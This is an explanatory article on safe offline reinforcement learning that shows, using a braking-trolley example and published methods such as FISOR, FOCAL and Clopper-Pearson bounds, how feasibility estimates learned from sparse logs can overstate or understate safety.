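# Overconfident Feasibility Judgments When Safety Is Learned Only from Logged Behaviour

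## What does it mean to judge from logs that a safe way forward exists?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed record of what another decision-maker did and what followed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. Letting a half-trained program experiment on patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals hold long records of physicians' treatment choices and how the patients fared.

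Safe offline reinforcement learning adds limits that the system must not break, such as keeping a car on the road or a robot arm clear of people. At any moment, the system must determine whether some course of action will keep it within those limits. If so, it can continue its task, but if not, the most it can do is keep the damage small. Sparse logs make this judgment more likely to be wrong, and whether it is too generous or too strict depends on the method that computes it.

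### States, actions and logs

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

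Suppose a warehouse trolley is rolling towards a painted line that it must not cross. Its state is its distance from the line and its speed. Once a second it either brakes or holds its speed. Braking reduces its speed by 1 m/s, and the trolley then rolls for a second at the new speed. If it brakes 4 m from the line at 3 m/s, a second later it is 2 m from the line at 2 m/s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, such as "brake whenever the line is less than 10 m away".

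The logged data are a table of such steps. One row might record that a trolley 4 m from the line and moving at 3 m/s braked, which left it 2 m from the line at 2 m/s with no violation. The learner cannot add rows. The rule that produced the actions in the table is called the behaviour policy, and often nobody knows it. For the trolley, it is the warehouse drivers' habits. If most drivers brake early, the table has thousands of rows for slow trolleys near the line and hardly any for fast ones.

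That unevenness is a matter of coverage, which is how often the logs contain the states and actions a judgment depends on. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) measure coverage by dividing how often a policy under consideration would visit each state and action by that pair's share of the data, then taking the largest ratio. If a new policy would brake late in 20% of its steps and late braking makes up 1% of the rows, the ratio for late braking is 20. If no row contains late braking, the ratio is infinite.

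The ratio concerns single steps rather than whole sequences, which makes the learner's job much easier. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks between the actions at random. Any particular sequence of 20 actions would occur about once in a million runs. But each action appears in half the rows, and because the state never changes, those rows are enough to predict the outcome of any sequence. The learner can therefore assemble a plan that never appears in full in the logs.

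### The violation value

Let *h* measure how badly a state breaks the limit, with zero or below meaning that it does not. For the trolley, *h* is the number of metres past the line, so 4 m short of it gives −4. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, use a quantity that one can call the violation value:

V(s) = min over policies π of [ max over times t of h(sₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s

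For each policy, the formula finds the highest constraint value reached when that policy is followed indefinitely from a given state. It then takes the lowest of these values across all policies. If the result is zero or below, at least one policy never breaks the limit, and the state is feasible. If it is above zero, every policy eventually breaks the limit. The safe set consists of all feasible states.

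The trolley starts 3 m from the line, moving towards it at 3 m/s. If it brakes at once and keeps braking, it rolls 2 m, then 1 m, and stops on the line, so the worst value of *h* along the way is 0. If it holds its speed for one second first, it ends up 3 m past the line. The minimum over policies of the worst value of *h* is 0, so the state is just barely feasible. If the trolley starts 1 m closer, even immediate braking leaves it 1 m over the line. The violation value is then 1 and the state is infeasible, although the trolley is still 2 m short of the line when it starts.

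Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed a set of this kind for a simulated car on a race track. The safe region shrinks inward from the track's edges as the speed goes up, for the same reason as with the trolley. (They measure margin where Zheng and colleagues measure violation, so their safe states have values of zero or above. The set is the same.)

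The vocabulary varies between papers. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "safe set" for the states with no current violation and "feasible set" for the states from which a given policy never reaches one. The trolley at 2 m and 3 m/s is in the safe set by that definition. Wang and colleagues follow the usage common in control theory, which reserves "safe set" for states from which the system can remain safe.

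A limit at every step is also stricter than a limit on average. According to Zheng and colleagues, most earlier methods for safe offline learning only kept the expected total safety violation over a run below some threshold. A policy can stay below that threshold while occasionally violating the condition that *h* stays at or below zero at every step.

### A tolerance for bad luck

Suppose the floor is wet, and each time the trolley brakes there is a 2% chance that the brake fails and the speed doesn't change. Taken strictly, the definition is now too restrictive to be useful. Only a stationary trolley meets it, because a long enough run of brake failures would carry any moving trolley over the line.

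Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, therefore count a state as safe if some policy can keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below a tolerance α. At 3 m and 3 m/s, the brake has to work three times in a row. The chance of that is 0.98³, or 94.1%, which leaves a 5.9% chance of a violation. At 4 m and the same speed, the brake can fail once, provided the trolley has already slowed to 1 m/s, and the chance of a violation drops to 4.0%. With α at 5%, only the 4 m state counts as safe.

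The tolerance applies to the whole run. A 2% risk on each of 50 independent steps gives a 64% risk over the run, so a system that checks only the next step against α can far exceed the tolerance. The tolerance also ignores severity, so crossing the line by a centimetre counts the same as crossing it by 3 m. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) replaces the plain probability with an average over the worst outcomes so that the size of the violation matters. The plain probability is enough for what follows.

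### From single steps to "some policy exists"

A state is feasible if there is some policy under which every later step is safe. A row in the logs records only the action someone took in one state and what came next.

The claim usually concerns a policy different from the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues describe learning from logs as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that differ from those in the data. A learner could avoid such questions by copying the drivers exactly, but then it could not improve on their driving.

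Even complete runs in the logs are limited evidence of whether a state is feasible. A logged crash does not establish that the state before it was infeasible, because a different action might have avoided the crash. Establishing infeasibility requires ruling out every policy, including those no driver tried. A logged run that stayed within the limit is more useful, because the definition requires only one safe policy. But it shows only what happened before the recording stopped, and on a wet floor it may have stayed within the limit by luck.

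Logs can also mislead when they omit something that affected both the drivers' choices and the outcomes. Suppose drivers brake early when they see a puddle and hold their speed when the floor is dry, but the table has no column for puddles. The rows with "hold" then come almost entirely from dry floors, so holding speed looks safer than it would be for a trolley that held its speed regardless. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when an unrecorded factor influences both the choice and the outcome, two different worlds can generate identical logs and still respond differently to an action that someone chooses freely. Collecting more rows of the same kind would not show which of the two worlds produced the logs.

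So a learner has to estimate the violation value. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that computing it exactly requires the transition probabilities and an evaluation over future trajectories. Their method, like that of Zheng and colleagues, approximates the value from logged steps. The minimum in the formula makes such approximations prone to a particular error.

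### Two ways to be wrong

An estimated safe set can include unsafe states or leave out safe ones. A false-safe verdict classifies an unsafe state or action as safe. If the system wrongly treats the trolley's state at 2 m and 3 m/s as feasible, it will let the trolley reach that state, after which no action can prevent the violation. A false-unsafe verdict classifies a safe state or action as unsafe, so the trolley stops early or avoids a route that would have been safe.

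Wang and colleagues measured how both errors affected driving on their race track. The car model was simple enough for them to compute the true safe set numerically and check each method's classifications against it. They then used each method to override a racing controller whenever the car got too close to danger. One method, which derives its safety boundary from a formula, had a false-safe rate of 25.5% and a false-unsafe rate of 12.9%. With it, the car finished only 68 of 100 runs without a collision. A neural network had no measurable false-safe classifications and a false-unsafe rate of 36.8%. With the network, the car finished every run without a collision and passed 90 gates on average, compared with 80 with the true safe set.

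That last comparison is a little surprising because the network wrongly refused more than a third of the classified states, yet the car did no worse in this race. Another task might require the very states the network refused. These methods also relied on known equations or a simulator, so the figures show the effects of each error but not how often learning from logs leads to it.

A method can make both errors at once. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports a filter that refused 42 to 44% of safe test steps and let through 1.1 to 1.3% of the hazards. A different filter using the same internal representation of the scene, with a 2% tolerance for accepted hazards, mostly refused between 14 and 18% of safe actions. The somewhat looser tolerance explains part of the gap, but how the filter draws the boundary also matters.

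The errors also differ in how long they last. Huh and Yang point out that a learner is unlikely to correct a false belief that a state is dangerous unless it visits that state. In their example of a corridor with five cells, the learner knows that three are safe and treats the other two as unsafe because it has never visited them. It adds the fourth cell to the safe set only after stepping into it and getting back reliably. A learner with fixed logs cannot explore this way, so its false-unsafe verdicts can stand indefinitely. A false-safe verdict is more likely to be discovered, because the system acts on it.

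### Chance and ambiguity

The brake's 2% failure rate is an example of chance, because someone who knew the rate exactly would still not know whether the brake will work next time. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the rate itself. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses the common technical terms, "aleatoric" for chance and "epistemic" for ambiguity, and gives the usual test, which is that more data can reduce ambiguity but not chance. In the puddle case, though, it would take a new kind of data, which either records puddles or includes actions chosen at random.

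An ordinary Markov decision process represents only chance and assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call this assumption restrictive in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The obvious workaround is to use a point estimate, treating the frequencies in the logs as the true probabilities. Grand-Clément objects that values can depend on the probabilities in complicated ways, so a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under others close to them.

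For the trolley at 4 m, one more failure in the logs can change the judgment. Suppose the logs contain 100 attempts to brake on a wet floor, two of which failed. The point estimate of the failure rate is 2%, the chance of a violation comes to 4.0%, and the state passes at a tolerance of 5%. A third failure among the 100 would have raised the estimate to 3% and the chance of a violation to 6.0%, and the state would have failed. The 4.0% figure does not reflect how easily this could have happened.

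### Three actions

In a smaller example, a system in one state can take action A, B or C. Each action ends the run at once, either safely or with a violation, so each has a single unknown violation probability. An action passes if that probability is at most 5%, and the state is feasible if at least one action passes. No hidden factor influenced the choices in the logs.

| Action | Times in the logs | Violations | Raw frequency | Coverage ratio if a policy always takes it |
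|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1.025 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0% | 41 |
| C | 0 | 0 | undefined | infinite |

The last column gives Jiang and Xie's ratio. B fills 10 of the 410 rows, so a policy that always takes B puts 41 times as much weight on those rows as the behaviour policy did. There is no frequency for C, but a learned model will still output a number if queried for one.

By the raw frequencies, A and B both pass, so the state is feasible. B is the action to take because it had no failures in 10 trials, while A had eight in 400, or 2%. But B may not be the safer choice, since its failure rate is based on only 10 trials.

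## Why does choosing the safest-looking continuation overstate safety?

A short record is far more likely than a long one to be free of violations by luck, which may be why action B looked safer than action A. If B's true violation rate were 20%, it would still have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of no violations in 10 trials. An action with a true rate of 2% has only a 0.03% chance of no violations in 400 trials. A rule that picks the action with the lowest observed violation rate therefore favours actions with few trials.

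The problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. Suppose a state has 20 actions, each of which leads to a violation 20% of the time, and the logs contain each one 10 times. With a tolerance of 5%, no action should pass, so the state is infeasible. In the logs, an action passes only if all 10 of its rows are clean, which has a 10.7% chance of happening. The chance that at least one of the 20 actions passes, and the learner therefore calls the state feasible, is 1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰, or about 90%.

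| Rows per action | True violation rate | Average frequency of the best-looking action | Chance that at least one action passes at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 30 | 20% | 7.6% | 19% |
| 100 | 20% | 12.8% | 0.04% |

With 100 rows per action, the false-safe verdict almost disappears, but the bias remains. The best-looking action still appears to fail 13% of the time, when its true rate is 20%. The verdict is right only because the 5% tolerance is so far below 20%. With a tolerance of 15%, at least one action would still pass 94% of the time.

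The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It occurs even if every risk estimate is right on average. The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the truly safest action, so on average it is at or below that action's true risk. It is strictly below unless the safest action comes out lowest every time. Overestimates of risk don't offset this, because the learner passes over actions that look worse than they are.

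### How the error reaches earlier states

Learners usually estimate the risk of a long course of action one step at a time. They compute a state's risk from their estimate for the next state, which in turn depends on the estimate for the state after that. Each of these computations is called a backup, and using one estimate to compute another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a corridor always leads to the state with 20 actions, and thousands of rows confirm this. The learner then gives the corridor the same estimated risk as that state, which with 10 rows per action averages 1% instead of 20%. More rows from the corridor would not correct the error. If a route passes through five such states one after another, its estimated risk averages 5%, while its true risk is 67%. A learner that can choose between several routes again picks the one with the lowest estimate, which favours routes whose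 risk is most underestimated.

### Learning the violation value from logged steps

The violation value contains a minimum over policies, so the same thing can happen to it. Zheng and colleagues deal with this in their method, FISOR (Feasibility-Guided Safe Offline RL). Let Q(s, a) be the violation value of a state when the first action is fixed as *a* and the best possible actions follow. FISOR starts from this backup, in which *s′* is the next state:

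Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }, where V(s′) = min over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Ignoring the discount factor γ, the formula takes the larger of the current violation and the worst future violation. Setting γ slightly below 1 (0.99 in their experiments) ensures that repeated backups settle on a single answer, which approaches the true violation value as γ approaches 1.

The problem is the minimum over a′, which covers every action the system could take, including those no one ever logged. A trolley 4 m from the line and moving towards it at 4 m/s can no longer stop in time. If it brakes, one second later it is 1 m from the line at 3 m/s, and if it keeps braking, it still stops 2 m past the line. Both states have a violation value of 2.

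Now suppose the trolley also has a parking brake that is too weak to slow it noticeably and that no driver has ever used while moving. A neural network trained on the logs still outputs a number for it. If that number is −0.5 at 1 m and 3 m/s, the minimum there becomes −0.5. The backup for braking at 4 m and 4 m/s then gives max{−4, −0.5} = −0.5, so the doomed state counts as feasible. If the network had output 5 for the parking brake instead, the minimum would not have changed.

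A system that could experiment would try the parking brake, roll over the line and correct its estimate. With only fixed logs, it can't correct the error, and further backups spread it to other estimates. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the minimum is taken over infinitely many actions that aren't in the logs.

### The expectile as a dial

The obvious remedy is to take the minimum only over actions that appear in the logs, but doing this directly requires a model of the behaviour policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid that with a technique called reversed expectile regression. They train a second network, V(s), on logged actions only, by minimising

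|τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u > 0) equals 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V(s) equals the average Q over the logged actions. If τ is 0.9, an action whose Q is below V(s) counts nine times as much as one whose Q is above it, which pulls V(s) down. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the lowest Q among the logged actions.

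Take a trolley 7 m from the line at 4 m/s. If it brakes at once, it stops 1 m short of the line, so Q is −1. If it holds its speed for a second first, it ends up 3 m over, so Q is 3. The state is feasible, but whether V(s) reflects this depends on τ and on how often the drivers braked:

| τ | V(s) if drivers braked in 50% of rows | V(s) if drivers braked in 5% of rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
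| 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | −0.96 | −0.36 |

At τ = 0.5, the state looks infeasible even if half the drivers braked, because V(s) reflects what happens under the drivers' mix of habits. At τ = 0.9, the estimate is correct only if braking was common. If braking was rare, the data contain too few examples of the safe action and the state is wrongly judged unsafe, an error that raising τ to 0.99 fixes in this example.

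But suppose that the few drivers who braked all happened to be on a strip of carpet, and that on the bare floor braking would not stop the trolley in time. The 5% column would contain the same numbers, but now τ = 0.9 would give the right verdict and τ = 0.99 a false-safe one. A high τ gives rare good results more weight, and training V(s) does not establish whether those results came from a good action or from luck.

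Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, tried several values of the expectile level τ. Their method learns a safety filter, which overrides any proposed action that would lead out of the estimated safe set. They applied the expectile directly to the values of the recorded next states, without a separate estimate for each action, so a lucky outcome has the same effect as a good choice. They describe the set at τ = 0.5 as the one induced by the behaviour policy and say it is typically too conservative.

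On a simulated vehicle steering round an obstacle, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.99 enlarged the estimated safe set and increased the share of safe runs from 96.5% to 98.3%. Somewhat oddly, the more permissive set led to fewer collisions, perhaps because the low τ distorted the boundary instead of just moving it outwards from the obstacle. The vehicle's motion involved no chance, so few lucky outcomes could influence the estimate at high τ.

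Tayal and colleagues got different results on three simulated walking robots with a speed limit, using public datasets that are not strictly deterministic. For the one-legged Hopper, raising the value from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the reward from 97 to 770 without any violations. Raising it further to 0.99 cut the reward to 527 and increased the cost, which measures violations, from 0 to 0.27. The other two robots showed the same pattern with smaller increases in cost. Tayal and colleagues settled on 0.9, which Zheng and colleagues also used.

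When they trained the filter with a learned model of the vehicle's motion instead of logged steps, the share of safe runs fell from 98.3% to 94.6%. They attribute the drop to actions outside the logs, but the logs contained random steering over the whole permitted range, so ordinary errors in the learned model may explain as much of it.

A method can penalise unlogged actions instead of restricting the minimum. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FASP, which labels each logged step with the largest discounted cost over a fixed number of later steps in the same run. This label doesn't take a minimum over actions, so it cannot favour estimates that are too low by chance. But it counts every logged crash against the state, even if different actions could have avoided it.

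FASP next generates new actions with a model of the logged behaviour, and a classifier picks out those that look unsafe or out-of-distribution. Training raises the estimated cost of these actions and lowers their estimated reward. This is a form of pessimism, the practice of lowering the estimated value or safety of uncertain options. Pessimism of this kind protects against the parking brake only if the classifier flags it.

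### Taking the larger of two estimates

FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning), the method of Keswani and colleagues, learns the violation value in much the same way as FISOR. Like FISOR's implementation before it, FOCAL trains two networks to estimate Q and uses the larger estimate, so an action looks safe only if both networks rate it as safe.

The correction works to the extent that the two networks make different errors. In the example with 20 actions, suppose each network had its own 10 rows per action. The chance that some action has clean rows for both networks would be 21%, compared with 90% for a single network. In practice both networks train on the same logs, so if an action's 10 rows are clean for one, they are clean for both. Splitting the rows between the networks would not help either, because both halves are clean exactly when all 10 rows are. Taking the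 larger estimate can still remove random variation from training, such as a stray low value for an unlogged action in one network. Keswani and colleagues did not test the correction separately, so how much it contributed to their results is unknown.

Both methods use estimated values to choose actions again when the system acts. FISOR draws 16 candidate actions from a model of logged behaviour and executes the one with the lowest Q. FOCAL also draws 16, discards those with Q above zero, and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward.

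Choosing the safest-looking option from more candidates worked well in tests, even though it might seem likely to produce more false-safe verdicts. When Keswani and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to 16, the cost on the Hopper task fell from 0.40 to zero. If the estimates contain some information, the action with the lowest one is usually safer than a random action, though the optimizer's curse makes it less safe than its estimate.

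### Averages over next states

Q can still be too optimistic when the minimum is restricted to logged actions. FISOR and FOCAL both fit Q by squared error, which trains the network to predict the average of its targets. If the same action can lead to different next states, Q averages over them, but a limit that must hold at every step has to be judged by the worst next state.

How much risk this allows depends on the scale of *h*. The benchmark that both papers use records only whether a step incurred a cost, so both set *h* to −1 for a safe step and 25 for a violation. If the estimates are exact and γ is practically 1, the violation value is −1 + 26p, where p is the probability of ever violating the limit under the best policy. This value is zero or below whenever p is at most 1/26, so a constraint meant to allow no violations tolerates a violation probability of up to about 3.8%.

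The tolerance is a by-product of tuning. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because training worked best when the average predicted value was close to zero. In separate imitation experiments they used 1, which by the same arithmetic means tolerating a 50% risk.

Discounting further overstates safety. With γ at 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur *k* steps ahead gives a value of −1 + 26 × 0.99ᵏ, which drops below zero once *k* exceeds 324. A state thus counts as feasible even if a violation 325 steps later is unavoidable. In short tasks with little randomness, neither effect matters much.

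### What the benchmark results show

Both papers report results on DSRL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks for safe offline learning. The scores below come from Keswani and colleagues, who ran both methods on 26 tasks in three groups. A cost of 1 is the permitted limit, and higher rewards are better.

| Task group | Cost of copying the logs | FISOR cost | FISOR reward | FOCAL cost | FOCAL reward |
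|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (robots) | 7.67 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (robots) | 10.58 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 3.21 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

FISOR and FOCAL were the only methods compared that stayed within the safety limit on every task. This is a strong result, given that copying the logged behaviour exceeded the limit many times over. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks it earned about the same reward with nearly three times the safety cost.

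Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the limit applies to the average cost per run and not to each state. On one driving-to-a-goal task, FISOR's cost was 0.83 of the limit of 10, or about eight units per run. An average can also hide rare disasters. For example, 19 runs with no cost and one with a cost of 150 average 7.5, which is within the limit.

Average cost is even less informative about the estimated safe set. It depends only on the states the policy visits, so a large false-safe region doesn't affect the average if the policy never enters it. An estimated set that is too small may lower the reward, but so may a poor policy.

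Keswani and colleagues therefore checked their critic directly by comparing its classification of each executed action with what happened in the rest of the run. On the three tasks with violations, the critic classified between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation as feasible. Across all five tasks they checked, it classified between 9.2% and 32.4% of the safe steps as infeasible. CarCircle was one of the three tasks with violations, but its cost in the main results is 0.00, so the check presumably used different runs.

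Some of the later violations might have been avoidable, so some verdicts counted as false-safe may have been correct in that a safe continuation existed but the policy didn't take it. The false-unsafe figures are more reliable because those runs stayed safe to the end. Two of the five tasks had no violations, so on those the check could find only false-unsafe verdicts.

They also retrained FOCAL on only the lowest-cost fifth of the runs, which left fewer examples near the boundary. The cost stayed at zero on all three tasks they tried. The reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, and it hardly changed on the third. The estimated safe set seems to have shrunk when its boundary was poorly covered. But the retained runs may also have been slower, and a policy that stays close to slow runs gets less reward whatever its estimated safe set.

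Zheng and colleagues tested replacing the violation value with the expected total cost, which is zero for a safe state and positive otherwise. Since a total cost can't be negative, almost any approximation error pushes it above zero, and the estimated infeasible region became much too large. Both versions used the same logs, so the change in the estimated region came from the choice of quantity. Over eight tasks, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, but the average cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12, mostly because of two tasks.

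### Actions with no data

For an action that never appears in the logs, the choice of which quantity to calculate can by itself determine whether the action is judged safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) defines the usual point estimate from frequencies in the logs and sets it to zero where an action has no logged data. The estimated transition probabilities for an unlogged action are therefore all zero, although they should add up to 1.

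A program that computes the chance of reaching danger multiplies each entry in an action's row by the chance of reaching danger from the corresponding next state, then adds the results. If the row is empty, the sum is zero, so the action looks perfectly safe. A program that computes the chance of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state does the same calculation with different values, so an empty row also gives zero, but here zero means certain failure.

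For the three actions in the earlier example, with a safe ending as the goal and a tolerance of 5%, the two calculations give:

| Action | Estimated chance of a violation | Estimated chance of a safe ending | Violation at most 5%? | Safe ending at least 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98% | pass | pass |
| B | 0% | 100% | pass | pass |
| C | 0% | 0% | pass | fail |

For A and B the two chances add up to 100%, so the tests agree. For C they add up to 0%, and the missing 100% counts as safety in one test and as failure in the other. A learner that picks the lowest estimated chance of a violation would rank C equal to B and above A, even though C has no data. A program that takes the worst violation value among the recorded next states has the same flaw. If an action has no recorded next states, only *h* of the current state remains, so the action looks safe whenever the current state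 is safe. Splitting C's row evenly between the two outcomes would make C fail both tests, but the 50% would be just as arbitrary.

Galesloot and colleagues use a shield, which removes actions judged unsafe before the agent chooses. They build it from ranges of probabilities instead of this point estimate, so empty rows do not affect it. Their shield tests whether the agent can reach a goal safely, but they mention that it could instead test only whether the agent avoids danger. In a shield built on the point estimate, switching to that test would change every unlogged action from forbidden to allowed.

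## What can logs with few or no failures rule out?

Action B's clean record may be luck, so a more cautious learner calculates the highest violation rate that could plausibly have produced the logs, instead of relying on the raw frequency. It accepts the action only if that rate is within the tolerance.

### An upper bound on the violation rate

If B's true violation rate is p, the chance of 10 clean rows is (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 10% that chance is 35%, and at p = 26% it drops just below 5%. A learner that accepts a 5% chance of error can rule out every rate above the point where the chance is exactly 5%:

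(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 25.9%

If the logs contain violations, the learner uses the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For *k* violations in *n* rows, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* rows out of *n*. For A, with eight violations in 400 rows, the solution is about 3.6%. C has no rows, so the logs rule out nothing and its bound is 100%.

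| Action | Rows | Violations | Raw frequency | Upper bound at 95% confidence | At most 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 2% | 3.6% | pass |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0% | 25.9% | fail |
| C | 0 | 0 | undefined | 100% | fail |

The learner still classifies the state as feasible, but now because of A. Without A, it would classify the state as infeasible, even though B may never fail. When data are thin, using this bound instead of raw frequencies makes the estimated safe set too small rather than too large.

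The bound is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, explain that this interval is often called "exact" because it holds for every true rate, but that the actual confidence is often higher than the stated 95%. The 95% means that if an action's true rate is above 5%, the method will pass it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an action that passed has a 95% probability of being safe.

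### How many clean rows are enough?

To pass at a tolerance of 5%, an action with no violations needs enough rows, n, that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 59 rows, because with 58 the upper bound on the violation rate is still 5.03%. With one violation, the action needs 93 rows.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, they can take 3/*n* as its maximum risk. At the time, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

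Fifty-nine rows are enough to accept an action that never fails. An action that fails 2% of the time is also within the tolerance, but it has only a 30% chance of producing 59 rows without a failure, so the learner would wrongly reject it 70% of the time. With 400 rows, the learner can allow up to 12 failures and would accept the same action about 94% of the time. More rows therefore help mostly by reducing false-unsafe verdicts, since the method already limits false-safe verdicts to 5%.

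Whether an action passes also depends on the formula. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, most programs that verify systems from samples have used Hoeffding's inequality, which in its one-sided form adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)) to the raw frequency. For A that gives 8.1%, so A would fail on the same 400 rows. An action with no violations would need 600 rows to pass instead of 59. Hoeffding's inequality is valid here, but it gives a looser bound because it applies to any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that a violation either happens or doesn't.

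The 5% chance of error also applies to each action separately. Suppose a state has 20 actions, all with a true failure rate just above 5%, and the logs contain 59 rows for each. The chance that at least one action has a clean record is 63%, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. The learner can correct for this by allowing each action a twentieth of the 5% chance of error, which raises the requirement from 59 clean rows per action to 117. For 1,000 actions, it would be 194 each. The correction adds fairly few rows per action, but each action must meet the full requirement to pass.

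### Transitions that never appear

The bound shrinks as a failure-free record grows, but it never reaches zero. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a die that shows the same face in a million rolls, which is extremely unlikely but still possible if the die is fair.

For a million clean rows, the bound is 0.0003%. Even a rate this low matters because feasibility concerns every later step, and at that rate the chance of at least one violation in the next million uses is 95%. The chance is the same over the next *n* uses after any *n* clean rows, because the bound is defined as the rate at which *n* uses in a row stay clean only 5% of the time.

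If a system runs indefinitely, the feasibility judgment can depend on whether the probability of failure is tiny or zero. A robot that patrols a loop with a one-in-a-million chance per lap of rolling off a ledge will eventually roll off, but if rolling off is impossible, it can patrol forever. No logs can distinguish these two cases for certain, so the learner needs an assumption that doesn't come from the logs.

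One option is to give the learner a known graph, which lists the states that can follow each state and action. For example, a floor plan might show a wall between the robot's loop and the ledge. The learner can then rule out moves from the loop to the ledge without any data, and use the logs only to estimate the probabilities of the transitions that the plan allows.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) measured how much it helps to know the number of different next states each action can lead to. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, their program estimated the probability of reaching a goal in 16 standard test models, with 30 minutes of simulation for each. With this information, the program narrowed the range of possible answers to less than 0.1 for all 16 models. Without it, the range fell below 0.1 for only six models and stayed at 1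 for five, meaning that the program had learned nothing about the answer for those five. In both cases, the program could generate as many new samples as time allowed, which a learner with fixed logs cannot do.

The other option is to use a known minimum transition probability. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early method that needed no other information about the system. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%. If B could lead to a violation, the chance of missing it in *n* rows would be at most 0.95ⁿ. For 10 rows this bound is 60%, so seeing no violation is only weak evidence that B is safe. For 59 rows it is 4.8%, so the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that B never leads to a violation.

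With the assumption, the same 59 rows imply that the violation rate is zero, instead of the at most 5% they showed without it, so the system can take B any number of times.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumed minimum. If B really fails 1% of the time, it has a 55% chance of producing 59 clean rows. The learner would then declare a violation impossible, even though one would be almost certain over 1,000 uses. A's eight violations in 400 rows are also hard to reconcile with a minimum of 5%. A minimum of 1% would fit A's record, but the learner would then need 299 clean rows. Ashok and colleagues consider a known minimum a fairly light assumption and give chemical reactions as an example, because chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates. The assumption is harder to defend for accidents, which can be arbitrarily rare.

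*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses both assumptions and Clopper-Pearson intervals to build shields. The intervals split the permitted error between an upper and a lower end, so an action would need 72 clean rows instead of 59 to pass.

### Records that end too early

All these calculations assume that each row is an independent trial under the conditions in which the system will later act. If either assumption is false, adding rows shrinks the bound without bringing it closer to the true failure rate.

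Suppose B causes harm 8% of the time, but half of that harm appears only after recording stops. The harm rate in the logs then settles at 4%, and with enough rows B passes. Adding more cases with the same cut-off would not correct the error, but following each case for longer would.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes policies for pain relief and sedation learned from records of 47,144 intensive care stays. A policy that only minimised pain favoured actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge, while a policy that also valued survival was associated with lower mortality. These associations were modest and did not come from a trial. A table that ended at discharge would have counted the stays of patients who died later as successes.

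### Choices based on unrecorded information

Operators also tend to avoid dangerous situations, so the logs contain few examples of them. If the logs record what made a situation dangerous, as they do for fast trolleys near the line, this gap is visible and the upper bound on the failure rate in those situations stays near 100%.

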